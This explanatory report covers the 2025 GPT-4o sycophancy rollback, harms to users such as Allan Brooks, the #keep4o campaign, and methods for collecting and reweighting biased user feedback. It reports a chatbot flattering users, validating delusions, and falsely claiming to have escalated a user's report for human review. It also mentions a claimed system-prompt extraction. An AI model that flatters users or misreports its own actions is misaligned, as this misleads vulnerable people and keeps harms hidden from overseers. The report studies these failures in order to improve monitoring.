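On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Its training had rewarded the model partly for thumbs-ups from users. OpenAI had begun withdrawing the update by Monday, April 28. The new version flattered people, and according to OpenAI it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### The version that won the A/B test

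*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose this version, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidates, and OpenAI gave the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety to small groups of users. The winner was a version called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but OpenAI released it.

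OpenAI's own account matches this and explains why the testers' unease carried so little weight. The company had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Its release process also had no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI was weighing a few people's impressions against good scores and satisfied users.

OpenAI states all of this as fact, and also that it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward, but it is less certain what caused the flattery. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together may have weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy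 worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so generally.

Other accounts are more definite. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined HH concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither of OpenAI's statements mentions the obvious check, which would be to train the same update without the thumbs reward and see whether the flattery went away.

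ChatGPT's hidden instructions may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them, and that they included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI confirms that it changed the instructions late on the Sunday to reduce the problem quickly. If the old instructions caused some of the flattery, the thumbs data caused less of it.

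Thumbs data probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic, though nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much. The ratings apparently brought users' preference for agreeable answers into training. None of these accounts compares dependent users with others or suggests that anyone was afraid to click the thumbs-down.

### The users who complained

Users began publicly mocking the update, HH, almost at once. One asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it said the idea had potential. By Sunday, two days after completing the release, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and it later thanked everyone who had spoken up. Users therefore exposed a fault that the company's tests had missed, which is evidence against any simple account in which users put up with faults without complaining.

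These users may have hated a version that the A/B testers had liked simply because they were different people, since those who post about new models are hardly typical. But they could also see many users' answers together, which a rating of a single answer can't capture. Someone who gets one flattering answer may well take it as a compliment and click the thumbs-up, but dozens of screenshots in which ChatGPT calls strangers geniuses look like a defect. The man with the soggy cereal also needed nothing from the answer. If the cleaner had asked about expanding her business and heard that her plan was brilliant, she would have had more reason to believe it.

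Other affected users had already written to OpenAI with praise for ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, said that this was how the company first noticed the new behaviour. The emails served as a warning only because someone read them and found them odd, whereas a thumbs-up from the same people would have looked like success.

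The public complaints also led to a smaller fix than it seemed. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but Altman soon conceded that "the last couple of" updates, including GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding by going back further, so GG became the default again, without a comparable outcry. Users are probably better at reporting a sudden, ridiculous change than a milder fault they have got used to.

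### What became of the promises

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to block releases for bad behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good, to take its expert testers more seriously, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" and let people choose between several personalities.

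ChatGPT users got a choice of personalities. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI later claimed to have cut poor responses by 65 to 80%. Santa Clara University follows that claim with a warning from Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them.

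The promise about long-term satisfaction matters most for feedback and is the hardest to check. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that two months later Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which the reporters took to include one-click ratings. Altman thought that the company had dealt with the worst effects of using these signals. Their attraction was the gain in daily use, which one person who had worked on GPT-4o described as "like a 'wow' bump".

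That doesn't prove OpenAI broke its promise, because a company can use more feedback and still favour answers that people are glad of months later. But OpenAI has stated its intention without publishing how it weights the feedback, so outsiders can't tell whether it favours such answers.

### A report that went nowhere

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, spent most of May 2025 in a delusion that ChatGPT helped build. Since OpenAI had withdrawn HH by then, he was probably using GG. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of the Times profile of him, says the delusion began when his eight-year-old son showed him a video about pi and he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. Over the next weeks, ChatGPT told him that he had invented a formula that could break the internet and that he should warn national security agencies. He asked it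 more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and it reassured him every time.

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses Brooks's transcripts, which run to over a million words, with his permission. Once Brooks had realised the truth, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about it immediately. ChatGPT answered that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When he asked whether that was true, it said that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked about his report, and ChatGPT said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

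ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether OpenAI's systems have flagged a conversation.

By this stage Brooks no longer thought well of ChatGPT. He had noticed the harm, blamed the chatbot and decided to report it, but the report failed because he gave it to the chatbot itself. The cleaner did the same when she told her chatbot about the fine and got an apology. A false confirmation is worse than no answer, because anyone who believes it will stop trying to reach the company. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in a confrontation with police that April. He had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

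The company could lose a larger share of dependent users' reports this way. In the earlier invented example, independent users reported 12 harms and dependent users reported 6. Suppose that a quarter of the independent users' reports go only to the chatbot, compared with two-thirds of the dependent users' reports, because dependent users are used to confiding in it. The company would then receive 9 reports from independent users and 2 from dependent users. Nobody has measured how many real complaints reach only the chatbot.

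Brooks was sceptical enough to write to OpenAI's support team as well. He described a severe psychological impact, offered the full transcripts and said he feared for other users. After some automated messages, the team sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He replied that he was reporting psychological harm and wanted the safety or legal team. The next answer was a standard text about chatbots' errors, which encouraged him to click thumbs-down on any response that was "incorrect or otherwise problematic". He wrote again with files of excerpts, but got no sign that anyone with the power to change ChatGPT had read them.

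Clicking thumbs-down, as advised, is a poor way to report this kind of harm because the button rates only one answer. Brooks's trouble had grown over thousands of messages, many of which would look merely enthusiastic on their own. He would have had to go back through the whole conversation and rate the answers one by one. Any thumbs-ups he had given while he still believed in the formula would presumably still have counted as praise.

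Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

Brooks's case does not clearly show dependence distorting feedback, because he had access to a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, through his job, and no one assessed how much he needed ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by lawyers representing him in a suit against the company, claims that he had no history of mental illness and had used earlier versions for months without incident. The transcripts do show that a user can complain clearly and repeatedly to no effect.

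Another man's story fits the theory better. James, whom Michigan Public (2026) interviewed, was still convinced he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across the Times article about Brooks. A few paragraphs in, he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me." Until then, he hadn't thought he had anything to report. He now helps moderate a support group that Brooks co-founded.

### Loud in the model's defence

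The people who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 readily recognised their loss. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that the removal was the biggest single complaint when OpenAI's team took questions on Reddit. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13.

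For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting was heaviest around GPT-4o's final retirement. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts by content, and classified 22,879 of them as giving a reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
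|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared working history | 11% |

Many of these people sound dependent in the sense used here. Lai quotes one who called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and described its removal as a "huge blow", and another who credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) claims that GPT-4o had professional, creative and clinical benefits, and denies that it was excessively flattering. Other users just thought its successor worked less well. One, quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), complained that it struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

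Fortune (2025) describes a wrongful-death suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, which alleges that the killer was already unstable when he encountered GPT-4o. It also describes seven other suits that blame ChatGPT for suicides and delusions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports a woman's allegation that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. These are all allegations, but if hers is true, the man got the documents he wanted, and the woman they harmed was not in a position to rate the responses.

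Some critics treat users' loyalty to a model as a symptom of dependence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. That may be so, but it would be dangerous to conclude that praise from an attached user can never count in a model's favour. People also protest about losing other models. In November 2026, users called the end of GPT-5.6 "painful" and its replacement inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

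Both accounts of GPT-4o can be true because they are mostly about different people. One user's relief from depression doesn't contradict another's delusion. The protest could only show the benefits, because people GPT-4o had harmed were unlikely to post under a hashtag for keeping it. Some of them are dead, and others, like James, had not yet realised what had happened. Wu's categories are reasons for keeping the model, so the study was not meant to count harms.

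OpenAI's own figure for GPT-4o's popularity wasn't neutral either, since use was low partly because OpenAI had restricted it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the company justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users; it would be 800,000 if the percentage applied to the 800 million who used ChatGPT each week. But since August 2025 OpenAI had offered the model only to paying subscribers, so most of the people in that calculation couldn't have chosen it. Wu notes that from September, ChatGPT could also switch to another model when a conversation turned emotional, regardless of which model the user had selected.

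As training feedback, the protests favoured the same kind of chatbot as the thumbs-up ratings. Vocal users had pushed OpenAI to make ChatGPT less flattering in April, but from August other vocal users pushed for a warmer chatbot. By mid-October 2025, Altman was saying that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The campaign continued after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes supporters in October 2026 asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights so that others could run it even if the company never did again.

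### From cases to rates

The GPT-4o update shows that a company can add users' ratings to the reward, get good A/B results, release a model and regret it within days. Brooks's transcripts show that a user can complain about ChatGPT to ChatGPT itself and the complaint can go no further. Each is a single case, so it can prove that something happens but not how often.

The counts differ enormously. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission had received seven complaints alleging that chatbots caused or amplified delusions and paranoia. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

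Dividing the seven complaints by 560,000 would not show how often people report this harm. Many of those 560,000 people would have been ill without ChatGPT, and few Americans, let alone users elsewhere, would think of complaining to a trade regulator. The 560,000 figure is also sensitive to small errors, like any estimate of something so rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just one healthy user in 2,000, those mistakes would make up about 70% of the total.

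The known cases are not a fair sample. Reporters and lawyers find people who recovered and wanted to talk, or whose families went through the transcripts after a death. They miss people who are still deluded, and they have little reason to pursue someone who got slightly bad marriage advice from a chatbot. The known cases therefore overrepresent the most dramatic harms and include almost none of the most ordinary ones.

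A complete list of everyone ChatGPT had harmed would not show whether dependence makes people report harm less, unless it also recorded who had depended on the chatbot. Brooks, for example, reported the harm three times, but it still isn't clear whether he was dependent.

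## Collecting reports that users would otherwise withhold

Brooks complained without being asked, and companies mostly rely on volunteers like him to learn about harm. A company could instead choose whom to ask, when and about what. In the earlier invented example, the chatbot did harm in 600 of its 10,000 conversations with dependent users, who noticed 300 of the harms, blamed the chatbot for 150 and reported 6. Asking users about every conversation could raise the number of reports from 6 to at most 150. To learn about the other 450 harms, the company would need questions that users can answer without having blamed the chatbot, or a way to detect harm that nobody noticed.

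### Choosing people at random

Some users know that the chatbot served them badly but don't get round to saying so. The company could prompt them by sending a small random share of all users a short question, such as whether anything the chatbot told them had caused a problem. It would also record who received the question, so that it didn't mistake silence for approval.

People can ignore an invitation, though. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies at three workshops. One participant expected most people to ignore automated pop-up surveys, and the answers to come from unhappy users. This is an untested opinion, and the mostly positive ratings of Claude suggest that unhappy users don't always give most of the feedback.

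The fewer users reply, the more the company has to guess about how many were harmed. Suppose 60% of the users it invites reply, and 10% of those, or 6% of everyone invited, report a harm. The true share of invited users who were harmed is then 6% if the chatbot harmed none of those who stayed silent, and 46% if it harmed all of them. If only 2% reply, and 10% of those report a harm, the range is 0.2% to 98.2%.

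High reply rates are possible even on painful subjects. Boudreau, González-Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Survey Design as a Tool for Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, report that 63% of the garment workers they tried to phone took part, and that nearly all the rest couldn't be reached. A chatbot company could send its question to many users, then phone a small random sample of those who didn't answer, or pay them to reply. If this sample described much more harm than the first group, the company would know not to trust the first group's answers.

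The company would do better to sample users rather than conversations, and to invite extra people who show signs of dependence. In the earlier example, dependent users are 5% of all users but supply about 34% of the ratings. A random sample of 1,000 users would include only about 50 of them, too few to learn much from. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 340 from dependent users, but it would over-represent the heaviest users.

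No published trial appears to have tested whether random invitations uncover more harm from chatbots.

### Asking again later

The cleaner could not have reported her fine on the day she got the tax advice. Some months later, the company could show her the old answer and ask whether she had acted on it and what had happened, which would give her time to notice the harm. The Tanzanian mothers whom Kruk and colleagues interviewed again weeks later reported more abuse than they had at first, but they were also no longer at the clinic, so the delay may not fully explain the increase.

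How long the company should wait before asking users about harm depends on the type of harm. Someone may regret an angry message within an hour, while a tax office can take a year to send a fine. The company could randomly assign each user a delay, such as a week, two months or a year, and ask each user only once to avoid pestering them. Comparing the groups would show how long different harms take to surface.

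The answers will often arrive too late to stop a release. A company that tests a new version for a week can't wait a year to learn about fines, and by then it may have withdrawn the model that gave the advice. Late answers can still guide the training of later models. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops also complained about the effort of tracking results over long periods.

Waiting to ask for feedback also has drawbacks for the user. The company has to keep the conversation, and someone who has made up with her husband may not want a notification about their quarrel. Waiting doesn't remove dependence either, so a user may be just as ready to excuse the chatbot a year later.

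### Asking people who have left

Former users no longer need the service, so they should have less reason to excuse it or to fear its owner. In the Facebook experiment, people valued the site less after four weeks away, though this may be because they had lost the habit of using it. A chatbot company could contact a random sample of people who have cancelled or haven't logged in for two months, and ask them to re-rate some of the chatbot's answers they rated as users.

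A study that asks people who left the service to reconsider their earlier ratings should ask similar people who stayed to do the same. Hindsight could change both groups' ratings, so only the extra change among those who left could be related to leaving. Even that would be hard to interpret, because people who leave are often already unhappy.

Exit surveys would recover some of the reports a company loses when independent users leave without complaining. They are much worse at reaching dependent users, since people who can't leave never receive one. The cancellation page is also a poor place to ask. If it offers a discount to customers who say the service is too expensive, many will say so whatever their real reason.

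A benefits office could survey people after their claims end, when they no longer have a payment at stake. But people who expect to claim again may still be just as careful about what they say.

### Asking what happened

Of the women in Dar es Salaam who answered at home, 70% reported disrespect or abuse, but only 28.6% said they were dissatisfied. So at least 41% of the women reported mistreatment without saying they were dissatisfied. A survey that asked only about satisfaction would have missed most of the women who reported mistreatment.

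A chatbot company could likewise ask users whether, in the past three months, they had paid a fine, missed a deadline, or sent a chatbot-written message they later regretted. The cleaner could report her fine even if she blamed it on an obscure rule. A tax adviser could then compare the fine with the chatbot's answer. In the invented example, the company could learn of the 300 harms that dependent users noticed, not only the 150 they blamed on the chatbot.

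People also get fined for reasons unrelated to chatbots, so the company would need to compare users of different versions. It would also miss any harm it hadn't thought to list.

### A better form

Many companies could start by improving the forms they already have. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback. The other 32 usually let people comment on a single text answer but rarely on a whole conversation, as Brooks would have needed to do. Where a form listed possible complaints, it always covered answer quality but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content.

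The researchers then had 24 eBay employees assess existing tools. They designed a prototype and tested it with 13 eBay users in one-hour video calls. Each user watched a demonstration of an AI feature, imagined that it had gone wrong in one of ten ways, and showed how they would report the problem to the company.

Some people who imagined a serious harm at first ignored the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons because they thought the buttons were for voting. They looked for a way to report the problem or contact customer support. Some expected, or at least wanted, to tell the chatbot itself, which is how Brooks's first report got lost. Frik and colleagues recommend adding a separate "Report a problem" option alongside the thumbs buttons.

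Participants also tended to take "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous, and doubted that they could recognise a legal or privacy violation. This is another reason to ask users what happened, since the cleaner knows that she was fined but not whether the advice was unlawful.

Most participants were not very concerned about the company knowing who they were. Some wanted it to know so that it could reply to them, and a few doubted that a switch for hiding their identity would work.

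A test with 13 people is good at finding faults in a form. If a fifth of all users would have trouble with some part of the form, there is about a 95% chance (1 - 0.8¹³) that at least one of the 13 will too. But 13 people are too few to measure how common a fault is, and because the test had ten scenarios, few people tried each one. The study also didn't compare how many harms people reported through the old and new forms.

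The participants' problems were also hypothetical, and five of the participants used eBay's AI features less than once a year. The researchers didn't measure dependence. The participants' calm about being identified is therefore weak evidence of how a benefits claimant would feel.

### Measuring outcomes directly

A company can measure some harms without asking users about them. The company behind a booking assistant can check whether the booking exists. A company that sells a coding assistant can see whether programmers still use its code a month later. With the cleaner's permission, her accounting software could send the chatbot company a record of whether the tax office had corrected her return. This method could in principle detect all 600 harms in the example, because it doesn't require users to notice a harm, blame the chatbot for it or report it.

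Dependent users may have worse outcomes for reasons unconnected with the chatbot, since lonely people and struggling businesses are already more likely to run into problems. A fair test would randomly assign users to different versions of the chatbot. If a new version raised the share of small-business owners fined within a year from 1% to 1.5%, the company would need about 7,700 owners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest companies could easily run a test of that size, but most others could not.

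Emotional harm is harder to measure, but researchers can at least use a loneliness questionnaire to ask people about their lives rather than about the chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with their friends and family, they found a loss of satisfaction that ratings of the chatbot had not shown.

Participants in the NIST workshops thought that developers underuse the data they already have on how people use their products. They also warned about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, and about the temptation to look only where data is easy to get. A company can count failed bookings far more easily than failed friendships. If it rewards its model only for outcomes it can count, the model may well become excellent at making bookings but bad for lonely people.

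### When the company already has the conversation

Users who withhold reports out of fear need a different remedy. Hard garbling, which randomly records some "no" answers as "yes", led more garment workers to report harassment because a recorded "yes" no longer proved that a worker had complained. It worked partly because the factory had no transcript of what the supervisor had said. Garbling would protect chatbot users less because the company has their transcripts. The cleaner's transcript, for example, includes the bad advice, the fine and the apology.

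Suppose that this transcript makes the company 80% sure that she would answer "yes" when asked whether the chatbot had harmed her. If the survey turns 20% of "no" answers into "yes", a recorded "yes" raises that to

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20) ≈ 95%

In the earlier garment example, the figure was only about 36%. Garbling protects the cleaner much less because the company can already guess what she would say.

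A secure survey of chatbot users would therefore have to keep answers separate from accounts and conversations. The user's device could garble answers by randomly flipping some before sending them, so the company would never see the originals. With 100,000 respondents, these independent flips would add only about 0.16 percentage points of error to the estimated rate. The company would receive totals for large groups, such as everyone who had asked about tax that month.

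The company still wouldn't learn which answers to correct, and users would have to trust software they can't inspect, written by the company they fear.

Simply collecting less personal information may not be enough, since Boudreau and colleagues found that it did little to increase reporting in Bangladesh.

### Who receives the report

People who are afraid to complain usually fear what someone will do with the complaint. Anonymity reduces this fear by hiding their identity, but it also prevents anyone from asking them questions, verifying their account or compensating them. Sending the report to someone who has no power over them could remove much of the fear without those drawbacks.

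In the American system for reporting aviation safety problems, reports go to NASA, which doesn't license or punish pilots. NASA knows who sent each report and can phone them for details, but it removes the names before passing anything on. This system is one of the models for *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), a proposal to pool reports from people who believe a particular AI system has harmed them.

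Chatbot users could download a conversation and upload it to an independent reviewer's website, so the chatbot company wouldn't learn who had complained. The reviewer would read the conversation, ask the user follow-up questions, and send the company a description of each fault without the personal details. For rare problems, the reviewer would have to wait for several similar reports, because the company could otherwise identify the user by searching its own records.

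An independent reviewer could also insist on an answer from the company. Anonymity would not have helped Brooks, who wasn't hiding his identity from OpenAI and needed his report to reach someone who could get ChatGPT changed.

No direct evidence shows that chatbot users would tell an outsider more, and the garment study gives some reason for caution. Independent researchers asked all the questions in that study, yet many workers still seem to have held back unless garbling protected them, perhaps because they doubted the researchers' independence. A reviewer paid by the chatbot company would raise the same doubt.

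Sending reports to an independent body won't reassure every user. A user attached to an AI companion may fear that a report will lead to the companion's removal, and a powerful regulator is more likely than the company to remove it. Letting users say what they want done might help, but nobody could promise to follow every request.

### Regulators and incident databases

People can already complain to regulators about this kind of harm, but few seem to, judging by the seven complaints about delusions made to the US Federal Trade Commission. Nobody appears to publish a count of ordinary users' complaints across regulators and other outside bodies.

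*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting faults in AI, says that even experienced researchers struggle to find out where to send a report. Organisations that receive a report don't share it with others by default, so a person who has told one developer has to start again with the next. Someone in the state Brooks was in that May is unlikely to manage this.

Several organisations, including the OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT, keep databases of AI incidents. According to Rao and colleagues, each uses its own criteria, and one workshop participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. These databases are therefore unlikely to record a fine that a cleaner kept to herself, or a harm spread so thinly that no individual notices it.

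Pooling individual reports would bring in more ordinary cases. *Aggregated Individual Reporting* cites users' posts about the GPT-4o update as evidence that this can work. But a less obvious fault might draw far fewer reports. People have to know that they can report a harm, and a long form will deter many of them.

A system that pools reports should also not wait for several people to describe the same thing before acting. In most of the Bangladeshi teams where someone reported physical or sexual harassment, only one worker did. The researchers warn that a company requiring corroboration would miss most such cases. Chatbots that adapt to each user could cause harm that looks just as isolated.

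Even when many people use a reporting system, a rise in reports could mean that the chatbot got worse or that the reporting website got more publicity. Random surveys give better estimates of how common a problem is, but complaints are more likely to reveal problems that no one thought to ask about.

### Legal duties after release

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data for as long as the system is in use. This sounds close to what is needed, but "high-risk" covers only certain listed uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and some AI in regulated products. The list does not include an ordinary chatbot that helps with invoices.

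In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in some products. It is doubtful that the duty applies in practice, because the postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk.

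Public authorities have even longer to comply. A benefits office that is already using a high-risk system when the rules take effect has until 2 August 2030, as long as it doesn't significantly change the system's design. A chatbot that only takes claims and doesn't help decide them may never fall under the rules.

The regulation also dropped a planned binding template for monitoring. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The guidance would be a good place to recommend random and delayed surveys, because providers are otherwise largely free to choose their own methods and could consider the duty fulfilled after collecting years of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

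The Commission's AI Office now supervises compliance with the Act for chatbots whose maker also built the underlying model. It can act on complaints from the public, so it could serve as an independent recipient of users' reports. But a complaint has to allege a breach of the Act, and bad tax advice is probably not one. Providers of high-risk systems that the office supervises must also report serious incidents to it, though they can only report incidents they know about.

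A separate, voluntary code of practice commits its signatories to monitor their models after release. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. That chapter deals with large-scale risks, so a fine imposed on one person would hardly count.

NIST, the US standards agency, offers broader but voluntary guidance in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which it was still revising in August 2026. Under one provision, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.3* reproduces, organisations should give users and "impacted communities" ways to report problems and appeal outcomes, and should use these reports when they evaluate a system. NIST also wants organisations to have policies for weighing feedback from outside the team that built or deployed the system.

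This wording covers people who never used the chatbot, such as the sister the cleaner didn't apologise to. None of the surveys described above would reach her, because the company doesn't know she exists. She would have to find out that a chatbot had advised the cleaner and then find somewhere to complain.

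## Adjusting training and release decisions for biased feedback

A company that starts surveying random users will still have years of volunteered ratings, and most of its new feedback will still come from users who choose to give it. It can correct some of the bias afterwards. Statistical weights can fix an imbalance in who responds. But if dependence has changed what people think of an answer, the company needs to get better evidence about the answer itself or limit which decisions it bases on ratings.

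### Giving rare respondents more weight

Recommender systems, which pick films or products for people, had this problem long before chatbots. People mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so the ratings a site collects are too favourable. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, corrected for this with inverse-propensity weighting, a method that survey and medical statisticians already used. A propensity is the chance that the site gets to see a particular rating, and the method divides each rating by it:

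estimated average = (1/N) × sum of (rating / propensity)

The sum includes only the ratings people gave, while N also counts the ratings they could have given but didn't. If a group of people gives a rating one time in ten, each of their ratings counts ten times.

To test the method, Schnabel and colleagues took film data in which they knew every rating and hid about 95% of them, leaving a mix of stars like the one people post. They then compared two prediction systems, one that mistook some one-star films for five-star films and another that made the same number of mistakes with four-star films. The first system's true average error was 0.102 stars, and the second's was 0.026. Calculated from the visible ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse system look better. Weighting recovered both true figures, but the researchers had set the propensities themselves and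 so knew them exactly.

In the earlier invented example, a reliance-building answer beat a frank one in 52% of comparisons when dependent users supplied 40% of them. Suppose dependent users are 10% of all users. Out of 1,000 comparisons, they supply 400 and choose the reliance-building answer 292 times, while everyone else supplies 600 and chooses it 227 times. To match the user base, the company weights each dependent user's comparison by 10/40, or 0.25, and everyone else's by 90/60, or 1.5. The reliance-building answer is then chosen in about 413 of 1,000 weighted comparisons (73 + 340), or 41%, so the frank answer wins.

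If 70% of users are dependent, the reliance-building answer still wins about 62% of comparisons even with correct weights, because weighting gives every user equal influence but doesn't change the feedback they give.

The company also has to decide whose views the weights should represent. When half of the independent users left in the earlier example, dependent users rose from 25% to 40% of those remaining. Weighting feedback to match current users would therefore keep the reliance-building answer at 52%, while weighting it to match everyone who ever signed up would put it at 47%. The lower figure assumes that the independent users who stayed have the same tastes as those who left, which is doubtful because the people who most disliked being reassured may have left first.

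### What the weights require

Weighting can't correct for a group that never responds, so every kind of user must have some chance of responding. A group that rarely responds is almost as hard to correct for. In the example with 600 harms to dependent users, each harm had a 1% chance of producing a report, so each of the 6 reports counts as 100 harms. Chance alone would typically shift the number of reports by about 2.4 and the estimate by about 245 harms. If the company mistakenly put the chance of a report at 2%, the same 6 reports would give an estimate of 300 harms. Schnabel and colleagues describe a variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which often reduces the noise but adds a small bias.

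Chatbot users also write their own questions, so the people who judge one kind of answer may differ from those who judge another, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. For example, medical experts ask more specialised questions and prefer answers full of jargon. A preference model that ignores this could learn that jargon is good for everyone.

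Comparing answers within each type of user can correct for this bias, but only if each type sees every kind of answer. If lonely users get only warm replies, the company can't tell from their ratings what they would have thought of a frank one. It could find out by showing both kinds of reply to a random sample of users.

### When unhappy users stay silent

Weighting by topic or type of user works if, within each group, happy and unhappy users are equally likely to respond. Fear and courtesy break that condition. A selection model tries to deal with this by estimating people's opinions and their willingness to respond together. For thumbs data, a simple version is:

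chance of a thumbs-up = q × a

chance of a thumbs-down = (1 - q) × b

Here q is the share of users who are satisfied, a is the chance that a satisfied user clicks, and b is the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 50 thumbs-ups and 50 thumbs-downs. It could be that 800 users were satisfied and 6.25% of them clicked, while 25% of the 200 dissatisfied users did. It could also be that only 200 were satisfied and 25% of them clicked, while 6.25% of the 800 dissatisfied users did. Both cases produce the same clicks, so the company can't tell whether q is 80% or 20% without outside knowledge of a and b.

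*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* measured how much that knowledge matters. The Cisco researchers took public answers that GPT-4 had already scored, counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, and simulated users who rated only some of the answers. The true satisfaction rate was 62.5%. The table gives each method's error in percentage points.

| How much likelier dissatisfied users were to respond | Raw clicks | Weighting by topic | Selection model with assumed response rates |
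|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Up to 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| Up to 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

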